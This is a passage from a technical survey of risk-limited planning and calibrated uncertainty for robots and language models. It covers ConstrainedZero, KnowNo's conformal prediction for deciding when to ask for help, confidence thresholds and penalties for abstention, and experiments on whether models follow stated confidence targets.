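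The program also keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest risk estimates for the actions it has tried, and never applies one stricter than the target, so at least one action is always available. If the safest action has an estimated risk of 8%, the program will accept 8% even though the target is 1%. The target is therefore not a hard constraint by the definition used for the two doors. Huang and colleagues' truck stops when it runs out of budget, whereas this planner relaxes its limit and continues.

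Moss and colleagues tested the program on three tasks, with 100 runs of each. In the first, an agent that is unsure of its position must stop at a goal, and it fails if it stops anywhere else. In the second, an aircraft must not come within 50 metres of another aircraft's altitude as they meet. In the third, an operator must inject carbon dioxide underground without any leak. They also trained a version whose threshold stayed fixed at the target.

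| Task | Target | Failures, moving threshold | Failures, fixed threshold | Return, moving / fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the goal | 1% | 1% | 66% | 13.1 / 27.5 |
| Avoiding a collision | 1% | 0% | 3% | −0.74 / −1.00 |
| Storing carbon dioxide | 5% | 5% | 69% | 2.6 / 6.2 |

Surprisingly, the version with the stricter rule failed far more often. Moss and colleagues explain that a fixed threshold doesn't account for the outcomes of the planner's actions. The scoring formula may be another reason. It gives a score of zero to any action that breaks the limit, so when every action breaks it, a slightly risky action scores the same as a disastrous one. If that is what happened, the fixed version's main problem was that it lacked a fallback, and a rule such as "take the least risky action" might have prevented many of its failures.

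BetaZero, an earlier program from the same group, subtracts a penalty for failure from its reward. Moss and colleagues tried penalties from 10 to 1,000 on the first task, and none gave as good a combination of safety and return as *ConstrainedZero* achieved with its moving threshold and a single stated target.

These results depend heavily on the network. When Moss and colleagues removed it and kept the moving threshold, the failure rate was 32% on the collision task and 100% on the storage task. Zhitnikov and Indelman object that a network trained in simulation has an unknown error in the real world. They add that if an action looks safe at first but dangerous later in the search, *ConstrainedZero* doesn't remove that action's influence from the averages.

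Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the moving threshold may cause deviations from the target when the planner uses approximations, but they cite their experiments as evidence that it works. A hundred runs are too few to confirm a 1% failure rate. One failure in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate as high as about 5%, and zero failures are consistent with a rate as high as about 3%. Checking a limit like JPL's 0.0001 this way would take about 30,000 runs with no failures.

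## A robot that asks for help when its calibrated confidence is too low

The rover planners calculate risk from a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and the theorems about Alice and Bob assume that each agent's beliefs are correct. A robot that plans with a language model often has neither such a model nor correct beliefs. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, addressed this by first testing the language model on tasks with known answers. Their planner, KnowNo, uses the results to decide whether the robot may act alone or must ask a person.

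Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The instruction is ambiguous, and the metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire.

KnowNo has the language model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". It shuffles the options, labels them A to E and asks the model which is correct. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text, so KnowNo can read off the probability of each letter. Using letters avoids a bias against long sentences, which tend to get lower probabilities because more factors are multiplied together. In a test with vague instructions such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help 79% of the time when Ren and colleagues scored letters and every time when they scored whole sentences.

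### Setting the cut-off from 19 past tasks

The letter probabilities may be badly calibrated. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, which builds answer sets from past examples. Suppose the designer has 19 past tasks with known right actions and wants the set to contain the right action in 90% of new tasks.

1. For each past task, take one minus the probability that the model gave the right action. This is the error score. If the right action had a probability of 0.85, the score is 0.15.
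2. Sort the 19 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 19 + 1 by 0.9 and round up if necessary. The result is 18, so the 18th smallest score is the cut-off.
4. In a new task, keep every action whose error score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the four largest scores are 0.55, 0.62, 0.80 and 0.93, the 18th smallest is 0.80. The robot then keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.20.

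| Candidate action | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.52 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.31 | Yes |
| Pick up the plastic bowl | 0.09 | No |
| Pick up the metal bowl | 0.05 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.03 | No |

Two actions remain, so the robot asks the person to choose between them. If the plastic bowl had a probability of 0.70 and the metal bowl 0.14, only one action would remain and the robot would carry it out, even though the 90% rule for the two doors would forbid acting on a probability of 70%. In KnowNo, the 90% is the share of tasks in which the right action is among those that remain.

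The 90% share comes from ranking the new task's error score together with the 19 old ones. If all 20 tasks come from the same source and their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. The right action survives if its score takes one of the first 18, which has a probability of 18/20. Statisticians call the condition on the order exchangeability, and independent draws from one unchanging source always satisfy it.

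This argument does not depend on the quality of the model's probabilities. A poor model gets high error scores on the past tasks, which raises the cut-off, leaves more actions in the set and makes the robot ask more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E. With a target of 85%, the robot reached the right plan 87% of the time with either model, but it asked for help in 86% of tasks with GPT-3.5 and 67% with PaLM 2.

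The number of past tasks limits how high the target can be. With 19 tasks, the highest usable target is 95%, and the cut-off is then the largest score. A 99% target needs at least 99 tasks, and the JPL poster's limit of 0.0001 would need 9,999.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 19 tasks the designer might have collected. About one set in a hundred would give a cut-off with a true rate below 70%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 tasks and calibrated slightly more strictly, so that a single fixed set has a 99% chance of meeting the target. A 90% target requires calibrating for about 93%.

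### Covering a task with many steps

A 90% success rate at each step doesn't give 90% for the whole task, because the chance of an error grows with each step. The steps also depend on one another, because each action changes what the robot faces next.

Ren and colleagues solve both problems by calibrating on whole tasks. Each past task's error score is one minus the lowest probability the model gave to the right action at any step. If the right actions in a three-step task had probabilities of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80, the score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. They choose the cut-off from these scores as before and apply it at every step of a new task. The cut-off keeps all the right actions exactly when it keeps the least likely one, so a 90% target now applies to the whole task.

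The past tasks include only situations reached through correct actions, whereas a real robot may make a mistake and end up in an unfamiliar situation. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a task counts as a failure after the first mistake.

Like the rover's chance constraint, the limit now applies to the whole run, so longer tasks require more caution at each step.

### How often the robot asked

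Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots. In one test, an arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a person's tastes, but the language model had information about only some of those tastes. In another, a mobile robot fetched, stored or threw away objects in an office kitchen.

| | Sorting food | Kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Right plan | 76% | 87% |
| Task completed | 74% | 76% |
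| How often the robot asked | 58% of steps, 92% of tasks | 67% of tasks |
| Right plan if it never asked | 41% | 62% |

The plans met their targets, but the robot needed help in most tasks. Much of this was due to the wording of the instructions. In a simulation with a target of 85%, the robot asked for help in 18% of tasks when the only difficulty was an unusual name for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, and in 69% when the instruction left the position unclear, as in "next to the bowl".

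Ren and colleagues also tried a simpler method that adds actions to a list, most probable first, until their combined probability passes a chosen level. They tuned it to produce correct plans as often as KnowNo. It asked for help at 72% of steps in the sorting test and in 81% of kitchen tasks. KnowNo's cut-off reduced both rates by 14 percentage points.

### What a higher target costs

Asking is an information-gathering action, like listening at the doors, but one correct answer tells the robot which action to take at that step. In the 19-task example, raising the target from 90% to 95% moves the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.93. The robot must then keep every action with a probability of at least 0.07, so it would ask even when the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.70 and the metal bowl 0.14.

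In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) measured how often teams of up to 15 simulated household robots needed a person's help. With GPT-3.5, the teams succeeded 94.6% of the time when the target was 90%, and 96.6% when it was 95%. The table shows the share of decisions that needed help.

| Language model | 90% target | 95% target |
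|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 25% | 40% |

Halving the permitted failure rate raised the number of requests by 60% to 82%. The choice of model had a larger effect. Llama 2 needed about three times as much help at the lower target as GPT-3.5 did at the higher one. All of these models are old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current robots.

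A robot can also seek help from software before asking a person. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which an uncertain robot first asks a conventional planning program for a different sub-task that would also advance the mission. For example, if the mission is to deliver either a drink or an apple, a robot unsure how to deliver the drink can deliver the apple instead. The robot asks a person only if there is no alternative. The system needed less help than KnowNo to achieve the same success rate.

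### An average over tasks

KnowNo's guarantee doesn't apply to any particular task. In one kitchen trial, the instruction was to put the soda in the drawer, but there were two drawers and two sodas. Only putting the Coke in the top drawer passed the confidence threshold, so the robot would have acted without asking. That happened to be what the person wanted. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers.

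A robot can also do well on average but poorly on one kind of task, like the agent that usually located the tiger correctly but was often wrong when it said "right". A designer could set separate cut-offs for clear and ambiguous instructions, but would need enough past tasks of each kind.

The guarantee also does not apply separately to the tasks in which the robot acts alone. In the kitchen test, the robot acted alone in 33% of tasks and had the wrong plan in 13%. If all the wrong plans had occurred when it acted alone, its error rate in those tasks would have been 39%. I think the error rate when the robot acts alone matters more than the overall rate if its unsupervised actions can cause harm, and the designer should measure it separately.

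### Wrong answers and failed actions

KnowNo's guarantee of task success assumes that the person always answers correctly. The person picks the right action if it has survived and stops the robot if it has not. If 5% of answers were wrong, the food-sorting robot's success rate could fall by up to 9 percentage points, because it asked for help at 58% of its steps, or about 1.7 times per three-item task. Raising the target success rate makes the robot ask more often, which exposes it to more wrong answers.

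Ren and colleagues also assume that the robot can carry out the action it chooses. In the kitchen, its movements succeeded about 86% of the time, so it completed only 76% of tasks despite having the right plan in 87%.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this second assumption. The robot generates ten possible movements and predicts the result of each. A vision-language model then describes the results in words and judges which ones match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If one movement passes the confidence cutoff, the robot carries it out. If several options pass, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the person to guide its arm and learns from the correction.

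With a target of 85%, the robot kept the right options at least 85% of the time in simulation and on a real arm. Yuan and colleagues checked clear instructions, ambiguous ones and tasks beyond the robot's ability separately, which partly addresses the concern about averages. In a cup-moving task, a person had to guide the robot 6% of the time, compared with 10% if the person decided when to step in. The guarantee still assumes that the descriptions match what the movements would do, and each test set had only 40 examples.

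### When conditions change

If new tasks differ from the past ones, the new error score is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, and the guarantee fails. A robot calibrated in one kitchen may miss its target in another. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that changing the settings used to run a language model can break the calibration even when the tasks stay the same. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, recommend re-estimating reliability after each change to the model or the machine.

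One way to handle limited changes in the source of tasks is robust conformal prediction, which makes the cut-off more cautious so that the guarantee covers every source within a certain statistical distance of the original. The designer has to choose that distance in advance, and a larger distance makes the robot ask more questions.

Another approach is to keep adjusting the cut-off during use. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) does this for a robot that learns from an expert who gives only occasional feedback. When the expert's behaviour shifts, the robot's measured uncertainty rises and it asks for more feedback. But the guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it covers only the long-run error rate, so the robot could make many errors just after a shift and still satisfy it.

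### Agents that influence their own data

An agent can also cause the change. Suppose a delivery robot's designers record how pedestrians move around it, then use the recordings to set a safe distance. If the robot then keeps farther away, pedestrians may walk more boldly, so the recordings would no longer describe them. New recordings would lead to a new distance, which could change the pedestrians' behaviour again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

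*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a safety margin that stays valid after everyone has reacted to it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) instead limits how much a new policy can change the error scores and adds that amount to the cut-off. This second method needs a reliable limit on how strongly people will react.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that an agent knows exactly how its own choices will change. Suppose a robot's old, safe policy takes a shortcut in 10% of runs, one-fifth of the shortcuts fail, and the normal route never fails. The old policy's risk is then 2%. A new policy would take the shortcut in 60% of runs, so each past shortcut should count six times as much, and the estimated risk is 12%. If the user tolerates a risk of 5%, the robot may take the shortcut in at most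 25% of runs.

The method finds such a compromise by limiting how much more likely the new policy can make any action than the old, safe policy did. It starts close to the safe policy and loosens the limit while the estimated risk stays acceptable, with a margin added because the data are finite. In experiments on designing biological molecules, moderate risk limits sometimes improved the results because the agent wasted fewer trials on designs that couldn't work. The guarantee assumes the environment stays the same, so it covers changes in the robot's choices but not changes in how pedestrians respond to them.

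The most direct solution is to measure again after every change. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. The robot estimates how far its next movement is from what an expert would do, and asks the expert if the estimate is above a threshold. It later adds the expert's corrections to a memory of examples. This changes its behaviour, so the old threshold may no longer be valid.

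To set the threshold, the designer runs whole tasks with each candidate value and counts the failures. Suppose the failure rate may be at most 20%, and the designer tries ten thresholds on 100 runs each, accepting a 5% chance of approving any threshold whose true failure rate is higher. Splitting that 5% evenly allows a 0.5% chance of wrongly approving each threshold. If the true failure rate were 20%, nine or fewer failures would occur about 0.2% of the time and ten or fewer about 0.6%, so a threshold passes only with nine or fewer. Of the thresholds that pass, the designer picks the one that has the robot ask for help least. After each update to the memory, the designer repeats the process with fresh runs.

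These runs include the expert's answers, so failures that the expert causes are also counted. The expert therefore doesn't have to be perfect, as long as they are as reliable in use as during calibration.

In simulation, the robots met their target success rate in 11 of 12 settings and reached 78.9% against a target of 80% in the other. With one of the three models, the average success rate was 62.8% without help and 72.0% when the robot asked for help at 49% of its decisions. Asking equally often but at random gave 65.5%, so the robot's estimates helped it choose when to ask. For the longest tasks the target was 40%, and the robot with the same model needed help with two-thirds of its decisions to reach 42.7%.

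Repeated calibration is practical in a simulator, which can reset the same task for each threshold. In a real kitchen, testing ten thresholds with 100 runs each would require 1,000 supervised tasks after every update, some of them with thresholds that turn out to be unsafe.

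## A language model told to answer only above a stated confidence

KnowNo's designer has to collect past tasks with known answers and recalibrate when conditions change. It is much less work to write the limit into the prompt and leave the language model to apply it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this in the tests developers use to compare models. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, say, 90% confident. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a mistake would lose a stated number of points.

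Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Of the ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit and one gave partial credit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test with 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many mistakes. If each right answer earned one point and each mistake lost one, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

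### The penalty that matches a threshold

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right and L the penalty for a mistake. Answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, and declining earns 0. Answering is therefore better when p is above L / (1 + L).

To put this break-even point at a chosen threshold t, the designer sets L = t / (1 − t). The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t),

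which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

| Threshold | Matching penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

A 90% threshold therefore means that one mistake cancels nine correct answers. For a 75% threshold, the 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2, but with that penalty answering breaks even at 67% confidence. The 2026 article gives the correct penalty of 3.

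The 2026 article also describes this incentive as a reward for declining. A correct answer earns 1, a mistake earns 0, and declining earns t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the earlier scores of 1, −t / (1 − t) and 0, so the best choice at every level of confidence is the same under both scoring rules. For example, when t is 0.75, getting 75% credit for "I don't know" is equivalent to losing three points for a mistake.

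### The break-even point at the two doors

In the Tiger problem, the penalty is ten times the reward. If the only alternative to opening a door is to walk away with nothing, opening one breaks even at a confidence of 10/11, or about 91%.

More generally, opening is worth 110p − 100 on average, so if the alternative is worth v on average, the agent should open when p is above (100 + v) / 110. An agent that can keep listening has a more valuable alternative than walking away, so it should require more confidence before opening.

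| Alternative to opening a door | Average value | Confidence needed to open |
|---|---|---|
| Listening once, with no chance to open afterwards | −1 | 90.0% |
| Walking away | 0 | 90.9% |
| Listening further, when already 97% sure | 7.8 | 98.0% |
| Listening further, when already 99.5% sure | 8.6 | 98.7% |

The last two rows assume that the agent opens only one door, doesn't discount future rewards and follows the best policy after listening. 97% is below the 98.0% it needs, so it should still wait for a lead of three.

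The formula t / (1 − t) therefore matches a threshold to a penalty only when the model must either answer or give up, as it must when answering from memory. An agent that can search for more evidence has a third option.

### Is a hard limit only a price?

This equivalence supports an argument against hard limits, because a threshold implicitly sets a penalty for mistakes. Whoever sets a limit of 90% has in effect decided that a mistake is nine times as bad as a correct answer is good, whether or not they thought about it. That ratio should depend on the stakes. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift.

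No single confidence threshold suits both the lift question and the acronym question, because a mistake about the lift does far more harm. Suppose that a right answer to either question earns 1 point and that a wrong capacity figure for the lift loses 1,000. The threshold for the lift should then be 99.9%. A 90% rule would let the model answer when it is 95% sure, for an average loss of 49 points. If a mistake about the acronym loses only half a point, the threshold for that question should be 33%. The 90% rule would make the model withhold an answer that it is 80% sure of, even though giving it would earn 0.7 points on average.

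If the reward and the probabilities are correct, a hard limit either changes nothing or lowers the expected reward, as in the two-door example. The reason to use a limit must therefore be that the reward is difficult to get right.

Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm varies with the question, the application and the user. Developers would struggle to agree on the right penalties. A stated threshold allows objective grading even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. An auditor can check whether a model follows the threshold by comparing its accuracy and error rates at different thresholds. Ramirez and colleagues prefer limits to penalties for a similar reason.

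A hard limit can also protect against a mistake in the reward. If a designer enters the penalty for opening the tiger's door as −20 instead of −100, an agent that uses only the reward will open a door rather than walk away when it is more than 67% sure. After one growl it is 85% sure, so with no time to listen again it would open a door, which is worth −6.5 on average with the true figures. A rule requiring 90% confidence would prevent this. The misprinted penalty for the 75% threshold could cause the same problem on a small scale, because a model that is 70% sure should answer according to the printed penalty but decline according to the threshold.

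A designer can use both a penalty and a limit. The reward can then make the agent more cautious than the limit requires, but never less. In the lift example, an accurate penalty already requires 99.9% confidence, so a 90% limit has no effect. When the tiger's penalty is too low, the limit sets the confidence the agent needs. The acronym example is still a reason to avoid a universal limit, which suggests keeping hard limits for actions where a mistake could do serious harm. Even for those actions, a limit gives no protection if the agent's probabilities are wrong.

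### Confidence affects whether models answer

An instruction to answer only above 90% confidence works only if the model has some measure of its own confidence and uses it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions.

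First, the models had to choose an answer, and GPT-4o was right 63.7% of the time. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probability it gave to its chosen option, after calibrating these probabilities on another 1,000 questions.

The researchers then added a fifth option, to decline. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%. Its earlier confidence was a far better predictor of which questions it would decline than the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant information. At a confidence of about 77%, the model was as likely to answer as to decline, although nobody had given it a threshold.

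To test whether confidence causes this behaviour, Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's internal activity while it read 500 questions. They added or subtracted the difference between its activity on questions where it was more confident and questions where it was less confident. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions at the largest reduction in confidence they tried and 7.0% when they increased its confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the change mainly affected its willingness to answer.

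Finally, they told the models to answer only above a stated confidence threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it did not apply the threshold accurately. The fitted equation implies the following behaviour when GPT-4o is 80% confident.

| Stated threshold | What the instruction requires | How often GPT-4o declines |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Answer | 30% |
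| 46% | Answer | 50% |
| 70% | Answer | 68% |
| 90% | Decline | 80% |

GPT-4o is therefore too cautious at low thresholds, but it still answers about one time in five when the threshold requires it to decline. Part of the caution may come from the prompt, which described declining as asking an all-knowing model for help, and that sounds better than leaving a question unanswered.

The wording mattered even more for Gemma. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. Their results show that a model can use its confidence to follow a threshold, but they don't show that it will do so with an ordinary prompt.

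### Declining more often is not the same as obeying

More capable models also respond to stated thresholds without meeting them. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions with thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. With one exception, the models declined more questions each time the threshold rose. But at 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at the 90% threshold also means fewer than 90% of the model's answers were right.

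Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models showed almost no response to the stated penalty for a wrong answer. They asked ten models questions from three tests, including the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, and varied the penalty in the prompt from 0.1 to 100. A penalty of 100 should make a model decline unless it is 99% sure. The models still answered almost everything, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence made little difference.

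Kumaran and colleagues gave the models a threshold and told them to compare their confidence with it, while Wang and colleagues varied the size of the penalty. Working out a threshold from a penalty is an extra step, which may explain some of the difference in their results.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of offering a way to decline. The main experiment used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a 75% threshold, they declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share of questions declined by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have stayed the same or risen.

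The 91% alone doesn't show that the models were obeying a strict limit. Moon suggests also checking individual questions at several thresholds. A model whose confidence stays the same should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the least consistent model broke a rule of this kind on 40% of questions.

Another test gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. The 12 models averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46. But when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of questions it declined by only 3.4 percentage points.

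### Training a model to follow its target

Developers can try to teach this behaviour by putting the threshold in the training prompts and the matching penalty in the reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, did this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems, choosing a random threshold for each training example. The model learned to decline, but it did so about equally often at every threshold, even at 0%, where it should always answer. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on so many thresholds at once.

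*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in the training. The algorithm generates several responses to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response.

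Suppose a group has eight responses, of which six decline and two are wrong.

| | 50% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| Average reward in the group | −0.25 | −2.25 |
| Wrong answer's reward minus the average | −0.75 | −6.75 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | −1.73 | −1.73 |

The division removes the difference between the two penalties whenever a group contains exactly two different rewards, and the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same. The penalty can therefore affect the result only if a group contains correct answers, mistakes and refusals, and such groups were rare.

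The designers had therefore chosen the right penalty, but the training procedure mostly cancelled it. Stating a threshold in the prompt did not prevent this failure but made it easy to detect, because anyone could compare the model's behaviour at thresholds of 10% and 90%.

He and colleagues removed the division. Without it, the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, so examples with high thresholds could dominate the training. To prevent this, they multiplied all the rewards for an example by (1 − t)ᵇ and raised b gradually from 0 to 1 during training. At a 90% threshold, the rewards for a correct answer and a mistake start at 1 and −9 and end at 0.1 and −0.9. The break-even point stays at 90% throughout, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which choice is best.

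The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the smaller model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, averaged over eight tests. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When the researchers put the division back, the model again behaved almost identically at different targets, which supports their explanation.

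The trained model clearly responds to the target, but 81% is well short of 90%. He et al. define the target as the minimum accuracy across all the answers given, so it doesn't limit the risk of each answer, just as the requirement on Alice's success rate doesn't.

On competition mathematics, accuracy usually met or exceeded the target, even at targets of up to 95%, though the targets used in training went no higher than 90%. On a version of SimpleQA, the larger model fell short of its targets by an average of 36.8 percentage points, almost the same as the 37.2 points for a model with ordinary training. It declined more often, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable. Learning when to decline mathematics problems evidently did not teach it to recognise which facts it didn't know.

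Such learning can be fragile. After Moon tried to train a different model, OLMo 3 7B, the model answered about 1% of questions at a 75% threshold, but more than 93% when also asked to keep its reply to a few words.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can instead ask the model for its confidence and have a separate program withhold any answer whose stated confidence is below the threshold. The threshold is then a hard constraint on the stated confidence, and it holds even if the model becomes more willing to answer.

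Wang and colleagues applied such a rule to the answers and stated confidence of their ten models. It improved every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam when penalties were 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled to the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten scores remained below zero, the score for declining every question, because the models were too overconfident for the rule to block enough wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence, for example, averaged 89% and differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

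The 12 small models judged whether their own answers were right, and Moon used questions with known answers to convert these judgements into calibrated probabilities. With this correction, the outside rule responded properly to the threshold.

| Threshold | Share of questions answered | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

The calibration questions came from the same two collections as the test questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the rule let through 29% of answers at the 75% threshold, and the models did worse than if they had declined every question.

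He and colleagues also compared their method, which trains a model to apply the threshold itself, with an outside rule that checks the confidence that a model has been trained to state. Their method had no consistent advantage. Pooled over all the test questions, it scored higher with the larger model, at 0.261 against 0.236, but lower with the smaller one, at 0.214 against 0.235.

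## Language-model agents that must choose between looking further and acting

An agent built on a language model can usually search, run a test or ask someone before it commits, much as the agent at the two doors can listen again. It may stop looking too early or too late because its belief is wrong, making it surer than it should be, or because its decision rule, the way it turns a belief into an action, is poor even when the belief is right. Researchers can find out which by giving the agent the correct probabilities and checking whether it then behaves well.

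### GPT-4o at the two doors

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, tried this with the Tiger problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o played 40 games in each of three set-ups, with the usual rewards and a sensor that is right 85% of the time. Every game began with one growl, given without a penalty. In the first set-up, the model was given only the latest growl. In the second, it also kept written notes on where it thought the tiger was. In the third, a separate program used Bayes' rule to calculate the exact belief about the tiger's location and showed the model only that.

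| What GPT-4o saw | Further listens | Games won | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest growl | 0 | 32 of 40 | −12.0 |
| Latest growl and its own notes | 0 | 32 of 40 | −12.0 |
| Exact belief | 1.45 | 38 of 40 | 3.1 |

Without the exact belief, GPT-4o opened a door at once in every game, whether or not it kept notes. With it, GPT-4o behaved much like an agent following the 90% rule. After a first growl, such an agent needs about 1.7 more listens on average to reach a lead of two, and it then picks the right door 97% of the time. Chance could explain the difference between these figures and GPT-4o's.

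The prompt did not include the 90% cut-off, but it instructed the model to maximise its expected immediate reward, which implies the same cut-off as having one action left. GPT-4o could therefore apply a simple decision rule once it had the right belief, though not reliably. In a repeat of the experiment, it won only 21 of 25 games. An agent that always waited for a lead of two would have less than a 1% chance of losing four or more of 25 games, so GPT-4o probably opened some doors too early.

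A second listen does not improve the agent's chance of choosing correctly if it then opens a door whatever it hears. If the second growl agrees with the first, the agent's choice stays the same. If it contradicts the first, the agent has to guess. Averaged over both cases, the agent is right 85% of the time, the same as after one listen. In a run with more random sampling, GPT-4o averaged one further listen and again won 21 of 25 games.

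The comparison is weaker than it looks because the prompts for the first two set-ups omit the sensor's accuracy. Opening a door immediately makes sense if one assumes the growls are reliable, so the results may reflect either poor belief updating by GPT-4o or the missing accuracy figure. GPT-4o is also an old model. The abstract names six comparison methods, but Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only two of them alongside their own.

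A larger test showed no clear gain in average return. The model had to find and attack the vulnerable machines in a simulated network of six. Its average return was −5.4 with the latest scan result, 7.9 with its own notes and −2.8 with the exact belief, and the margins of error overlap heavily.

The design of this test may explain the result. A successful attack earns 20 points, a failed one loses 5 and a scan loses 0.5. If attacks on vulnerable machines always succeed, scanning a machine before deciding whether to attack it gains only about 0.25 points on average after subtracting the points lost for the scan, so better information can help only a little. The belief program also doesn't use the outcome of an attack to update its probabilities. After a failed attack, the model sees the same probabilities as before and no instruction to leave that machine alone.

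### Giving the agent its probabilities

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) separated the belief from the decision rule more cleanly. In the paper's three-box problem, one box holds a prize worth 1. The agent can check a box, or name one and end the game. Each check multiplies the eventual prize by a discount factor from 0 to 1.

When two boxes are left, one check shows which is correct, so the agent should name the likelier box without checking if its probability is higher than the discount. The confidence threshold is 90% with a discount of 0.9, but only 60% with a discount of 0.6, which penalizes checking more.

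Ding and colleagues gave 100 of these puzzles to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They varied whether the model was given each box's probability and whether it could reason in writing before acting. The table shows how often it followed the best policy.

| | No reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities withheld | 11% | 23% |
| Probabilities given | 20% | 94% |

The low scores in the top row are unsurprising because nobody can reliably find the best policy without the probabilities. In the bottom row, the model was given the probabilities, so the scores reflect only its decision rule. In one puzzle, the boxes had probabilities of 4%, 68% and 28%, and the discount was 0.2. Naming the second box at once is worth 0.68 on average. Without reasoning, the model didn't use the probabilities. It checked the 4% box, then the 68% box, and finally named the third for a prize of 0.04.

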